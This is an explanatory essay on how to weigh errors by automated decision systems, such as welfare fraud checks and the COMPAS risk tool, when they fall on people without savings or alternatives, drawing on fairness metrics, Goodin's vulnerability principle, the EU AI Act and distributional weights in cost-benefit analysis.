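# How to weigh AI errors that fall on people without alternatives or reserves

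## What an error rate measures and what it leaves out

Banks use predictive software to decide who gets a loan, clinics use it to decide whom to screen for diabetes, and public agencies use it to pick tax returns for audit. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, add kidney transplants, policing and child protection to the list. All such systems make errors about some people. Research on algorithmic fairness, which asks when automated decisions treat people justly, has mostly compared error rates between groups. It has focused less on how errors affect people, although the effects vary a great deal. If an agency stops a payment by mistake, a household with savings can cover the gap, while one without savings may miss the rent. Being wrongly refused a loan does less harm to someone who can apply to another bank. Deciding how to weigh errors when some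 fall on people with no other provider and no reserves involves statistics, welfare economics and the branch of moral philosophy that deals with who should get what.

### Two kinds of error, several denominators

Take a welfare office that pays a monthly benefit and runs an automated check for households that receive it without being entitled to it. When the check predicts that a household is ineligible, it flags the household and the office stops the payment. A *false positive* is a case the system flags although the thing it looks for is absent; here, an eligible household that loses its money. A *false negative* is a case the system misses although the thing is present; here, an ineligible household that keeps its money. ("Positive" carries no approval. In this office it is bad news.) Suppose the results for one district look like this:

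| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Ineligible | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 9,750 | 11,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the property the system predicts (here 1,000 of 11,000 households, or about 9%). The false positive rate is the share of eligible households that the check flags (500 of 10,000, or 5%). The false negative rate is the share of ineligible households that it misses (250 of 1,000, or 25%). An office that wanted a single figure could add up both kinds of error and report 750 wrong results among 11,000 households, just under 7%.

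A caseworker who reviews the 1,250 flagged households finds that 500 of them, or 40%, are eligible. These are the same 500 households that made up the 5%. Both percentages are correct, but the 5% is a share of all eligible households and the 40% is a share of all flagged ones. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this distinction with the difference between the share of people in jail who are innocent and the share of innocent people who are in jail.

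The two are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the people wrongly flagged divided by everyone flagged, which is the caseworker's 40% and not the 5%. An invented disease classifier in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can change the result. In a sample of 100 patients, it clears all 90 who are healthy and detects one of the ten who are sick. Its nine errors come to 9% of all patients, 90% of the sick patients and 0% of the patients it flagged. An *error rate* is the share of a stated set of people who receive a wrong result, and it is close to useless unless the set is named.

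Many systems produce a probability first and flag a case only when that probability passes a cut-off. Another property to check in these scores is *calibration* within groups, which means that among the households in any one group that receive a score of 60%, about 60% really are ineligible, and likewise for every other score. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that calibration and the false positive rate both depend on the number of false positives, but calibration concerns their share among people with the same prediction, while the false positive rate concerns their share among people with the same true outcome.

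### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 this difference between denominators led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool then sold by Northpointe. COMPAS scores arrested people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and courts in several parts of the United States use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, checked who was arrested again within two years, and counted every score above 4 as a flag.

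ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). False negatives were more common among white reoffenders, 48% of whom COMPAS had rated as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

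Northpointe defended COMPAS by using the defendants it flagged as the denominator. About the same share of them reoffended in both groups, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants by ProPublica's own counts. Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that other critics of ProPublica's article showed the scores were also well calibrated. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that started the argument remains.

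The COMPAS affair led to a demand for *equal error rates*, meaning that false positive rates, false negative rates or both should be the same for the groups being compared. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) formalized this as "equalized odds". *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the debate to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on school and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that they could not all hold at once. But the COMPAS affair made equal error rates a standard requirement in work on algorithms. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues count them among the three constraints that researchers most often want to impose.

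### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were both reporting true facts about the same table, and with different reoffending rates in the two groups there was little chance that both comparisons would come out equal. Chouldechova gives the relation between the quantities. Write *p* for the base rate and *v* for the share of flags that are correct. Then, in any table of this kind,

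false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have the same *v* but a different *p*, at least one of their error rates must differ. In the Broward County data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, though the mistake in the dataset will have inflated both figures.

The welfare office example illustrates this constraint. Suppose the office also serves a second district, with 10,000 eligible households and 4,000 ineligible ones, and the check has the same error rates there as in the first: 5% false positives and 25% false negatives. It flags 500 eligible and 3,000 ineligible households, so only 14% of its flags are wrong, compared with 40% in the first district. A caseworker would have good reason to trust a flag from the second district more. If the office required flags to be right 60% of the time in both districts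 and kept the false negative rate at 25%, the check would have to flag 2,000 eligible households in the second district, four times as many as before, and the false positive rate there would be 20%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted property receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who lack it. The last two conditions generalise equal false negative and false positive rates. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies whoever does the scoring, so returning the job to human officials does not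 remove the conflict. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes cases in which a calibrated score can equalise one of the two error rates while widening the gap in the other.

Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates; Long argues that it does not. Their dispute is about which errors to count and what to divide them by, and each side can reach its own answer without knowing what happened to anyone who received a wrong result.

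### Counting errors without their cost

Grazioso and colleagues construct a case in which groups of patients have the same error rate but face very different harms. A diagnostic system sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency, and it is wrong about 15% of the patients in each group. In one group, all the errors are routine cases marked as urgent, which causes those patients some unnecessary trouble. In another, they are all emergencies marked as routine, which puts those patients' lives in danger.

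Someone who believes in equal error rates can reply that comparing false positives and false negatives separately reveals the difference between the two groups. This reply is sound, but it assumes that errors of the same kind are equally bad for everyone who receives them.

Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing shows where that assumption enters. She imagines a rule that gives flagged defendants a long sentence and everyone else a short one, and calculates the expected difference in punishment between the non-reoffenders of two groups. This equals the difference between the two sentence lengths multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. When the rates are equal, the expected difference in punishment is zero, but only as measured in months of prison. With six extra months, one defendant may lose a job and another may lose a job, a flat and custody of a child, and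 the formula has no term for that difference. Chouldechova does not claim that it does, and she insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

Wilms and Heitz (2026) argue in *Fairness vs Performance* that unfairness lies more in the unequal impact of decisions than in the unequal decisions themselves, and that the usual measures leave impact out. They give the example of a medical treatment that helps patients who have the disease but harms everyone else through its side effects. Measures based on counts give both outcomes the same value. Following earlier work by Baumann and colleagues, they propose assigning a separate benefit or harm to each of the four possible outcomes: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The false positive rate is then the special case in which every positive decision has a value of 1 and every negative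 decision a value of 0.

This is a real improvement, since the auditor has to write down what each kind of result is worth. But a table with four values is still too coarse for the welfare office. It assigns the same value to all 500 eligible households that lost their payment, whether or not they had other money. The auditor would need to know the *well-being loss*, which is how much worse a person's life goes because of the error, as distinct from the money or service they lost.

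Practice is some way behind even the four-value table. *How is fairness measured in practice?*, by Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, surveys 312 articles that assessed or discussed the fairness of predictive algorithms on real data. Of the 989 uses of a fairness measure in those articles, 787, or about 80%, relied on counts of right and wrong results. Two articles involved consulting people who apply the algorithm in question, but none involved consulting the people it is applied to, who would be the obvious ones to ask how an error affects them. Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias, which leaves the choice largely to the companies that provide the systems and to standards bodies.

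Adding more measures will not fill the gap. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, because whenever the data on two groups differ, some further criterion will reveal a difference. Their theorem concerns recorded features. If an agency keeps no data on claimants' savings, or on whether they have relatives who could help, even an elaborate test of its data will miss these differences, which determine how much an error hurts.

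### A running example

Suppose the welfare office's automated check covers three groups, A, B and C, each with 10,000 eligible households. In each group, it wrongly stops one monthly payment of 300 for 5% of households. That makes 500 errors per group and 1,500 in all, every one a false positive. The groups differ in monthly income, and no household has savings. Because the error rates are equal, any difference in how the errors affect the groups must come from the households' financial position.

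| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible households | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Households that lose a payment | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Payment lost | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Monthly income, payment included | 3,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Income in the month of the error | 2,700 | 700 | 450 |

The numbers are invented. An audit for equal false positive rates would find no problem, and neither would an audit of the money lost, since each group loses 150,000. The groups differ only in the last two rows, which neither audit uses. For simplicity, all households in a group have the same income, and the error lasts one month. Whether a household can buy enough food that month with 450 depends on what rent and groceries cost where it lives, whatever the currency.

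## Buffers, alternatives and dependence

The households in groups A, B and C differ in income, but income is only one reason why the same error harms one person more than another. A rich patient can be badly harmed by a wrong decision if only one hospital has the treatment she needs, while a poor patient may be barely affected by a wrong refusal if a nearby clinic will see him. An error does more harm when the person has no buffer, has no alternative, has little power to notice or contest the error, or waits a long time for its correction. These four features often occur together, but each can also occur alone.

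### Four ways for the same error to cost more

A *buffer* is anything that absorbs a loss before it damages a person's life, such as savings, good health or family help. Take a woman with no savings who lives near three clinics. The booking software at one of them wrongly marks her symptoms as trivial and turns her away. She sees the mistake at once and complains, and the clinic corrects its record that afternoon. By then she has walked to another clinic. She loses only a morning's wages, but she has nothing to absorb the loss, and by the end of the week she is short of food money.

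An *alternative* is another way for a person to get what the system decides on or provides, without more expense or hardship than they can bear. A wealthy patient has no alternative if a hospital's approval software mistakenly refuses her the only drug for her condition and she cannot buy it elsewhere at any price. She still comes to no harm if she has a month's supply at home, her doctor spots the mistake and the hospital answers appeals within a week. Without those protections, her money would be useless. A buffer has to fit the loss, and here the buffer that protects her is her supply of the drug.

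The cost of an alternative matters as much as its existence. Suppose a lender will advance 300 to any household whose payment the welfare office has stopped, for a fee of 60. The fee is 2% of a month's income for a household in group A and 8% for one in group C, which must also find the 300 if the office is slow to repay it. An auditor who recorded only that loans were available to both groups would miss this difference.

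Some people have buffers and alternatives but cannot tell when to use them. Suppose a blind man uses a phone app that describes photographs, and it misreads the label on a packet of pills. He has money, a sighted neighbour and a second app, and the developer fixes reported mistakes within a day. None of this helps him, because the wrong description sounds like a right one and he has no reason to check it. People who do notice an error may still be unable to contest it. A prisoner may know that his risk score includes another man's conviction and have no hearing at which to say so.

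A long wait for correction is mostly a nuisance in itself and does its damage by using up buffers. If a tax authority's software wrongly withholds a well-off woman's refund, and the authority admits the mistake but takes fourteen months to pay her, she can live on her savings or borrow cheaply until then. A household with the same income as those in group C, 750 a month, but with savings of 600, can replace the missing 300 for two months. If the office corrects the error after one month, the household need not cut its spending. If the office takes five months, the household has to live on 450 a month for three of them. In general, savings of *S* cover *S*/300 months, and the household goes short for the rest of the wait. Cutting the wait from four months to two would spare every household of this kind a shortfall, whereas halving the error rate would spare only half of them.

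The remedies differ accordingly. An emergency payment supplies a buffer, and a second provider supplies an alternative. A clear notice with a phone number helps people contest the decision, and a deadline for the office shortens the wait.

### Dependence, poverty and vulnerability

A *dependent population* consists of people who need what a system controls and lack adequate alternatives to it. Dependence is always on a particular thing, and it comes in degrees. In the running example, no other office pays the benefit, so no household has another source for it. But a household in group A, left with 2,700, can probably do without the payment for a month, while one in group C, left with 450, may not be able to.

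Dependence is therefore different from poverty, though poverty makes it more likely because most alternatives cost money. The patient who needs the only drug is dependent despite being rich. The woman near the three clinics is poor, but she doesn't depend on any one of them as long as they don't all run the same software.

Dependence also differs from membership of a protected group, which discrimination law defines by a trait such as race, sex or religion. All the customers of a village's only bank depend on it, whatever group they belong to. Fairness audits usually compare protected groups, so they can miss dependence. If groups A, B and C contained the same mix of men and women, a comparison by sex would show equal error rates, equal sums lost and equal average well-being losses, even though well-being losses varied widely within each sex.

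Vulnerability is the broadest of these ideas. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) explain in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* that the word often means being at increased risk of harm or less able to protect oneself, and that in some sense it applies to everyone, because any body can fall ill. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American document on research ethics, instead named vulnerable groups, among them racial minorities, the very sick and people in institutions. Critics have called such labels both too narrow and too broad. Rogers and colleagues add that these labels invite paternalism, because officials come to see whole groups as incapable of looking after themselves. Schroeder and Gefenas propose defining vulnerability as danger from outside combined with an inability to protect oneself.

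Dependence is a more useful idea than vulnerability for judging errors because it is narrower. A frail old man is vulnerable to heatwaves whether or not he deals with the welfare office. Anyone who calls him dependent on the office has to say what he needs from it and why he cannot get it elsewhere, and an agency can usually find out both.

### When one loss causes the next

Rogers and colleagues describe a family that has to leave its home after a flood. In a rich country, with insurance, sound finances and government help, the family's difficulties will be temporary, but in a poor country with little or no support, the effect may be catastrophic and more or less permanent. Even if the flood does the same damage to both houses, the lasting harm depends on whether the family can stop that damage from disrupting the rest of its life.

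In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a disadvantage "corrosive" when it causes disadvantages in other areas of life. A "fertile functioning" is something a person can do or be, such as having secure housing, that brings other benefits. They argue that disadvantages tend to cluster in the same people, and that governments should look for the ones that cause the rest.

A stopped benefit payment can be corrosive, leading to further losses. Suppose a household in group C misses its rent, and the landlord adds a charge and then gives notice. The family moves somewhere cheaper, too far from the mother's job. By then the office has long since restored the 300, but the family has lost the flat and the mother has lost her job. The measured loss of well-being therefore depends on how far ahead the auditor looks, and an audit that stops after one month will make the errors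 in groups A and C seem more alike than they are. The loss also depends on circumstances unrelated to the software, such as whether the landlord is willing to wait for the rent.

Judging whether a given loss is corrosive requires evidence about what it causes. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* cites evidence on pretrial detention. A 2013 study by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation found that detaining low- and moderate-risk defendants, even for a few days, was associated with more new crime both before trial and years later. A 2018 study followed defendants for two years and found that those held for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested than those released sooner, after adjusting for their initial risk. Judges may detain people for reasons that a risk adjustment does not capture, so these findings do not prove that detention caused the harm, but they are what one would expect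 if even a short time in jail can unsettle a person's life.

Zhang then imagines a risk tool with a false positive rate of 20% for both Black and white defendants. Zhang argues that the errors would still do more harm to Black communities, because majority-Black neighbourhoods already have unusually high incarceration rates. With so many people in jail, each further detention strains the networks that everyone else there relies on. Zhang calls this "compounding injustice" and concludes that, if courts use such tools at all, they should lower the risk scores of Black defendants. This remedy is less convincing than the account of the harm. If the harm comes from the number of people a neighbourhood has already lost to jail, race is only a rough stand-in for it, and a Black defendant from a neighbourhood with few people in jail would also get the lower score.

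### Goodin's argument for a stronger duty

None of this shows that the welfare office owes group C more care than group A, since a larger loss might just be worse luck. The best-known argument for a stronger duty, from the philosopher Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), is roughly as follows.

1. People have special responsibilities to their children, friends, patients and clients, and they did not choose all of them.
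2. In each of these relationships, one person's interests depend heavily on what the other does.
3. This dependence, and not any promise or consent, is what gives rise to the responsibility.
4. The more one party can affect the other's interests, the greater the responsibility.
5. Strangers can depend on someone's choices in the same way as relatives and clients do.
6. So anyone with that kind of power over strangers has a special responsibility to protect them, in proportion to the power.

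Goodin, as quoted in the essay *The Vulnerability Principle*, writes that one is always vulnerable "to particular agents with respect to particular sorts of threats". Calling group C vulnerable is therefore incomplete without saying to whom and to what. Group C is vulnerable to the office when it stops payments. A stopped payment can do far more damage to a household in group C than to one in group A, so the office owes group C more care, such as a phone call before it stops the money. According to Rogers and colleagues, Goodin sees a particular danger of exploitation where one party has discretionary control over resources that the other needs and cannot obtain elsewhere. This situation is very close to the definition of a dependent population.

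The argument depends mostly on its third step. Dependence might be present in every special relationship without being the source of the duty in any of them. Parents' duties could come from parenthood, and doctors' duties from the job they took on. In Obler and Goodin's exchange *Defending the Welfare State* (1986), Jeffrey Obler disputes the claim that responsibility for needy strangers has the same source as responsibility for one's family.

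Voluntarists raise a more general objection, because they hold that people acquire special obligations only through their own voluntary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that, to them, it seems unfair that someone should have to sacrifice more for another person merely because of a relationship that neither chose. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* recounts that Goodin applies his principle even to promises and contracts, the voluntarists' favourite cases.

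He may not need to win that dispute. The encyclopedia also describes a woman in a bar whose neighbour has poison in her drink. If the woman knows about the poison, she must warn her neighbour, although she has promised nothing. Everyone has this duty towards everyone else, and it falls on her because she knows. Voluntarists don't object to general duties of this kind. The welfare office's duty can be justified in the same way, because everyone should prevent serious harm where they can, and the office controls the payment. On this reading the duty would pass to anyone better placed to help, but when people have no alternative, there is seldom anyone better placed.

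### A provider that did not create the dependence

A public welfare office exists to serve claimants, so it is an easy case for Goodin. A private business, such as a small-town pharmacy, is a better test. The owner's only competitor retired last year, and the next pharmacy is two hours away. She uses software to flag prescriptions that look forged, and it occasionally flags a genuine one. She did nothing to make the town depend on her. Does she owe her customers more care over these errors than she did when there were two pharmacies?

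On Goodin's view she does, and has since her competitor closed. Her customers' health now depends more on her decisions, and for Goodin it doesn't matter how that came about. Rogers and colleagues, following the philosopher Eva Kittay, argue that how one person came to be vulnerable to another often affects whether the responsibility is fair and what response is appropriate. The pharmacy case partly supports them. If the owner had bought the other shop to close it, she would owe the town something extra, perhaps help in attracting a new competitor. But a diabetic whose insulin she wrongly withholds is in the same danger either way, and the owner is still the person who can act in time. She therefore seems to have the duty whatever the history, though the history can add to it.

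The owner chose to remain a pharmacist and to use the software, although, as the voluntarist can rightly reply, she agreed only to sell medicines and never agreed to have the town depend on her. Goodin argues that professionals' duties follow from their clients' vulnerability, a view that *Professional Responsibilities* sets out for doctors, lawyers and teachers. On that basis, the owner should phone the doctor before refusing a prescription, or hand over a few days' supply while she checks, since neither is much trouble for her.

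A duty to keep the shop open at a loss would be far more demanding, and Goodin's argument supports it less clearly. His principle requires people to do only what they can. It also applies to the health authority, which has power over the same patients and a much larger budget. And if duties grow heavier as customers run out of other options, some owners may leave as well.

Rogers and colleagues also worry that a principle of "protecting" people gives too little weight to their ability to act for themselves. They prefer responses that restore that ability wherever possible. For the pharmacy, this means telling the customer that the software has flagged the prescription and how to challenge the flag. The owner might protect her customers just as well by quietly sorting out every problem herself, but if she overlooked one, the customer might not know to challenge it.

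### Being at another's mercy

If the welfare office's check made no errors for a year, the 1,500 households would keep their payments and there would be no losses to weigh. But if the office heard no appeals, all 30,000 eligible households would still be living on money that it could stop at will. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), calls this kind of power domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. The traditional example is a slave who is not free even though his kind master lets him do as he likes. Zhang draws on a related idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks equality means that people can relate to one another as equals, which domination prevents.

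If domination is a wrong in itself, dependence does more than enlarge the loss from an error. A sceptic will answer that a full account of well-being already covers everything bad about dependence. Dependent people worry, put up with poor treatment and keep quiet about it. Zhang notes that people who know a surveillance system is likely to misidentify them may restrict their movements before it has made any mistake about them. An auditor can count all these losses. If the office never errs and never threatens anyone, and the claimants never think about their dependence, it is hard to point to anything that has gone worse in their lives. The sceptic concludes that adding domination to these losses would count the same harm twice.

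The sceptic's account does not easily explain why most people would prefer an office where claimants have a right of appeal to one that relies on a soft-hearted manager, when both make the same mistakes, restore the same payments after the same number of weeks, and so cause equal losses. The sceptic can reply that managers get replaced, so the claimants' prospects differ even if their results so far do not. That explains much of the preference, but perhaps not all of it, because a claimant who has to plead for her own money may reasonably resent it even when she is sure to get it.

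Some employers make job applicants record answers to a camera or play computer games, which software then assesses. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that even if the software favours no group over another, it demeans people to have to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a good score. Employers use these tools mostly to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Narayanan also argues that comparing groups has distracted from the lack of explanations and appeals, particularly where agencies have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud.

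Software has no will, so any domination here comes from the people who control the software. Automation may reduce domination by caseworkers, who can no longer favour the claimants they like, while increasing the power of whoever sets the rules.

The two complaints are probably best considered separately. Losses of well-being, including the worry, count as part of the harm from errors. Domination is a feature of the whole arrangement and affects everyone subject to it, so it makes no sense to multiply it by the number of errors. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 2.5% would spare 750 households a lost payment but would not change the office's power over all 30,000. An effective right of appeal would reduce that power even if the software never improved.

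### Dependence in the EU AI Act

European law already treats dependence as a reason for concern. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to that list if it falls within an area Annex III already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already there. In judging the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, several of which closely match the features that enlarge a loss.

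| Feature | Closest criteria in Article 7 |
|---|---|
| No alternative | How far people depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out of it |
| Little power to notice or contest | Imbalance of power, or a vulnerable position in relation to the organisation using the system; whether a human can override it; whether EU law provides effective redress |
| Long wait for correction | How easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed |
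| No buffer | No separate criterion |

Much like Goodin's principle, the criterion on power concerns a person's position towards the organisation using the system. It mentions economic circumstances, but only as one source of a weak position. A household's lack of savings would be relevant if it made standing up to the welfare office harder, and less obviously so if it only made the missing payment hurt more. Another criterion, on the potential extent of the harm, could fill some of this gap, because it includes how intense the harm could be and whether it could fall disproportionately on a particular group. Under the rule on reversibility, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so an agency could not dismiss such harm because it can restore a payment the following month.

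Article 7 gives the criteria no weights, and the Commission must balance them against the system's likely benefits. The criteria help decide which uses belong on a list, but they are not a method for a company or an agency to compare one error with another. Cabral argues in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that a list was the wrong choice. In Cabral's view, the list and the fast procedure for amending it protect neither people's fundamental rights nor businesses' need for legal certainty, and a general test of risk would have stayed suitable for longer.

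The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of Article 7 unchanged but postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The part of the Act that contains Article 7 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's power to amend Annex III lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

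## Adding up the losses

The *aggregate view* holds that we should judge errors by the sum of the losses they cause, whoever bears them. Most public bodies already compare policies by adding up costs and benefits, so this is a natural place to start. The verdict depends on whether the auditor adds up losses of money or of well-being.

Groups A, B and C each lose 150,000 from their 500 errors, so judged by money alone, the welfare office has no reason to fix one group's errors before another's. Utilitarians recommend adding up well-being instead, and for that the auditor needs a rule for converting income into well-being. Economists often use the logarithm. Here, a household's well-being in a given month is ln(income/400), where ln is the natural logarithm. Well-being then rises more and more slowly as income grows, and equal percentage changes in income make an equal difference, so going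 from 500 to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1,500 to 3,000. The 400 sets the income at which well-being is zero, but it cancels out of every loss, since ln(before/400) − ln(after/400) = ln(before/after).

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the month's income lost | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Well-being without the error | 2.01 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Well-being with the error | 1.91 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
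| Loss per error | 0.105 | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Loss per error, compared with A | 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Sum over 500 errors | 53 | 178 | 255 |

Group C now bears more than half of the total loss. An office with a small budget for preventing errors should start with group C, and should be willing to spend up to 4.8 times as much to prevent an error there as in A. Errors in C weigh more because an extra unit of money adds less to people's lives the more they have, which economists call the *diminishing marginal utility* of income. The calculation counts a unit of well-being the same in every household, so a utilitarian can explain much of the unequal weight of these errors without any special concern for the worse off.

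### How fast the value of money falls

The logarithm belongs to a family of curves that differ in their *elasticity*, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of money falls when income rises by 1%. An elasticity of 0 amounts to adding up the money, and an elasticity of 1 gives the logarithm. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, explains that economists estimate the elasticity from people's decisions about insurance and saving. He cites a recent review that suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0. The choice of elasticity makes a large difference to the result in the running example.

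| Elasticity | An error in B, compared with A | An error in C, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (money) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.3 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 1.6 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 24.0 |

By these estimates the logarithm is a cautious choice, and 4.8 is more likely too low than too high. That figure also covers only the missing 300, so if the household later loses its flat, the auditor has to add that loss separately.

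### What people would pay

Cost-benefit analysis, the standard method for judging public projects and regulations, adds up gains and losses in money, including those where no cash changes hands. It values them at what each person would pay to get the benefit or avoid the harm. This *willingness to pay* depends on both how much people want something and how much money they have.

Suppose the office offered every household insurance against the 5% risk of losing a month's payment. If households value money as the logarithm implies, one in group A would pay at most about 16 for the month's cover, and one in group C about 19. The ratio between the groups falls from 4.8 to 1.2 because a family that can't spare 300 also struggles to spare 19. For harms other than lost money, the order can reverse. If a mistake makes everyone spend an afternoon in a queue, and everyone finds it equally miserable,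 households in group A would pay about four times as much as those in group C to avoid it.

The reversal is most troubling when lives are at stake. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay 300 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay 3 million for one fewer expected death, and economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, express it as a fraction. The numerator is the well-being a person gains by surviving, and the denominator is the well-being that an extra unit of money would bring. Being richer usually raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so the value rises with wealth for two reasons, and only the first concerns how good the person's life is.

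The household formula shows how much the denominator can matter. If death counts as zero and people will almost certainly survive the month, the value of a statistical life in group A is 12.8 times that in group C. If a diagnostic system missed the same number of fatal illnesses in each group, an analyst who relied on willingness to pay would judge the errors in group A almost thirteen times as bad.

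A utilitarian uses only the top of the fraction, which lowers the ratio to 3.2 but still favours the rich. Hammitt and Treich show that, under their assumptions, the utilitarian value of reducing a risk of death generally also rises with wealth, though usually by less, and that reversing the order requires giving extra weight to the worse off. The exact ratio is sensitive to the 400, which no longer cancels out. If well-being reached zero at an income of 100 instead, the ratio would be 1.7. So the utilitarian case for giving more weight to poor people's losses is strong for money but doesn't carry over to lives.

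In practice, few governments put a lower value on saving poorer citizens. Hammitt and Treich report that analysts almost always use one value for a country's whole population, partly because earlier attempts to vary it by age or income drew sharp public criticism. They add that, by the standards of cost-benefit analysis, a single value can bias the results when a policy affects rich and poor differently. But it may come closer to what people think is fair.

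### Correcting the sum with weights

*Distributional weights* keep the money figures and multiply each one by a number that is larger for poorer people. Britain's finance ministry explains how to calculate them in HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), its guide to judging public spending and regulation:

weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

The 1.3 is the elasticity, which the ministry takes from a review of international evidence. Analysts must first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, and they must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. If group B's income of 1,000 were the national median and all households were the same size, the weights would be about 0.24 for A, 1 for B and 1.45 for C. The equal losses of 150,000 would become about 36,000, 150,000 and 218,000.

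The ratio between C and A is now 6.1, although the table above gives 7.8 for the same elasticity. The ratios differ because a weight measures the value of the first unit of money a household loses, and each further unit lost does more harm. This hardly matters for a small loss, but the official formula understates the harm to a household that loses 40% of its income.

Using average incomes can cause a larger mistake. Suppose half the households in a district are like those in group A and half are like those in group C. Their average income is 1,875, and a household with that income would get 1.8 times group A's weight, but the average of the two groups' actual weights is 3.5 times group A's. Partly for this reason, Acland recommends using records of individual households where possible, and counting income after taxes and benefits. He also limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5, so that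 effects on the very poor do not outweigh everything else, and he admits that these limits are arbitrary. In the United States, the upper limit applies to people with less than about $14,000 a year. A further drop in income does not raise their weight, although they often have the least to fall back on.

The elasticity has no settled value, even within one ministry. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumed a value of 1.0 for comparing present and future benefits, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It can also be hard to tell whose income should set the weight. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how a benefit in one market can pass into others. Losses can also pass to others, as when a household in group C doesn't pay its rent and part of the loss falls on the landlord.

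In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees regulation, added weights with an elasticity of 1.4 to Circular A-4, its guide to analysing new rules. President Trump ordered the office to revoke that version on 31 January 2025, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the office did so in February and reinstated the 2003 version. By then Acland had helped the Food and Drug Administration with the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

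Opponents of weights often argue that taxes and cash benefits are a cheaper way to help the poor. Spending 1,000 to protect a poor family from a loss of 300 would be wasteful if the family would rather have 600 in cash. This is a good argument against expensive safeguards where a quick refund would do. But the welfare office can't refund a household until it knows it made a mistake, and by then the rent may be overdue.

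### Judging errors in aid

Governments that want to send money to the poor face a similar problem when they have no reliable income records. Many use a *proxy-means test*, which predicts how poor a household is from things officials can see, such as its assets. The test leaves out some poor households (exclusion errors) and includes some richer ones (inclusion errors). Leaving out a poor family is a false negative in this test, which is meant to detect poverty, but the same kind of mistake is a false positive in the welfare office's check, which is meant to detect ineligibility.

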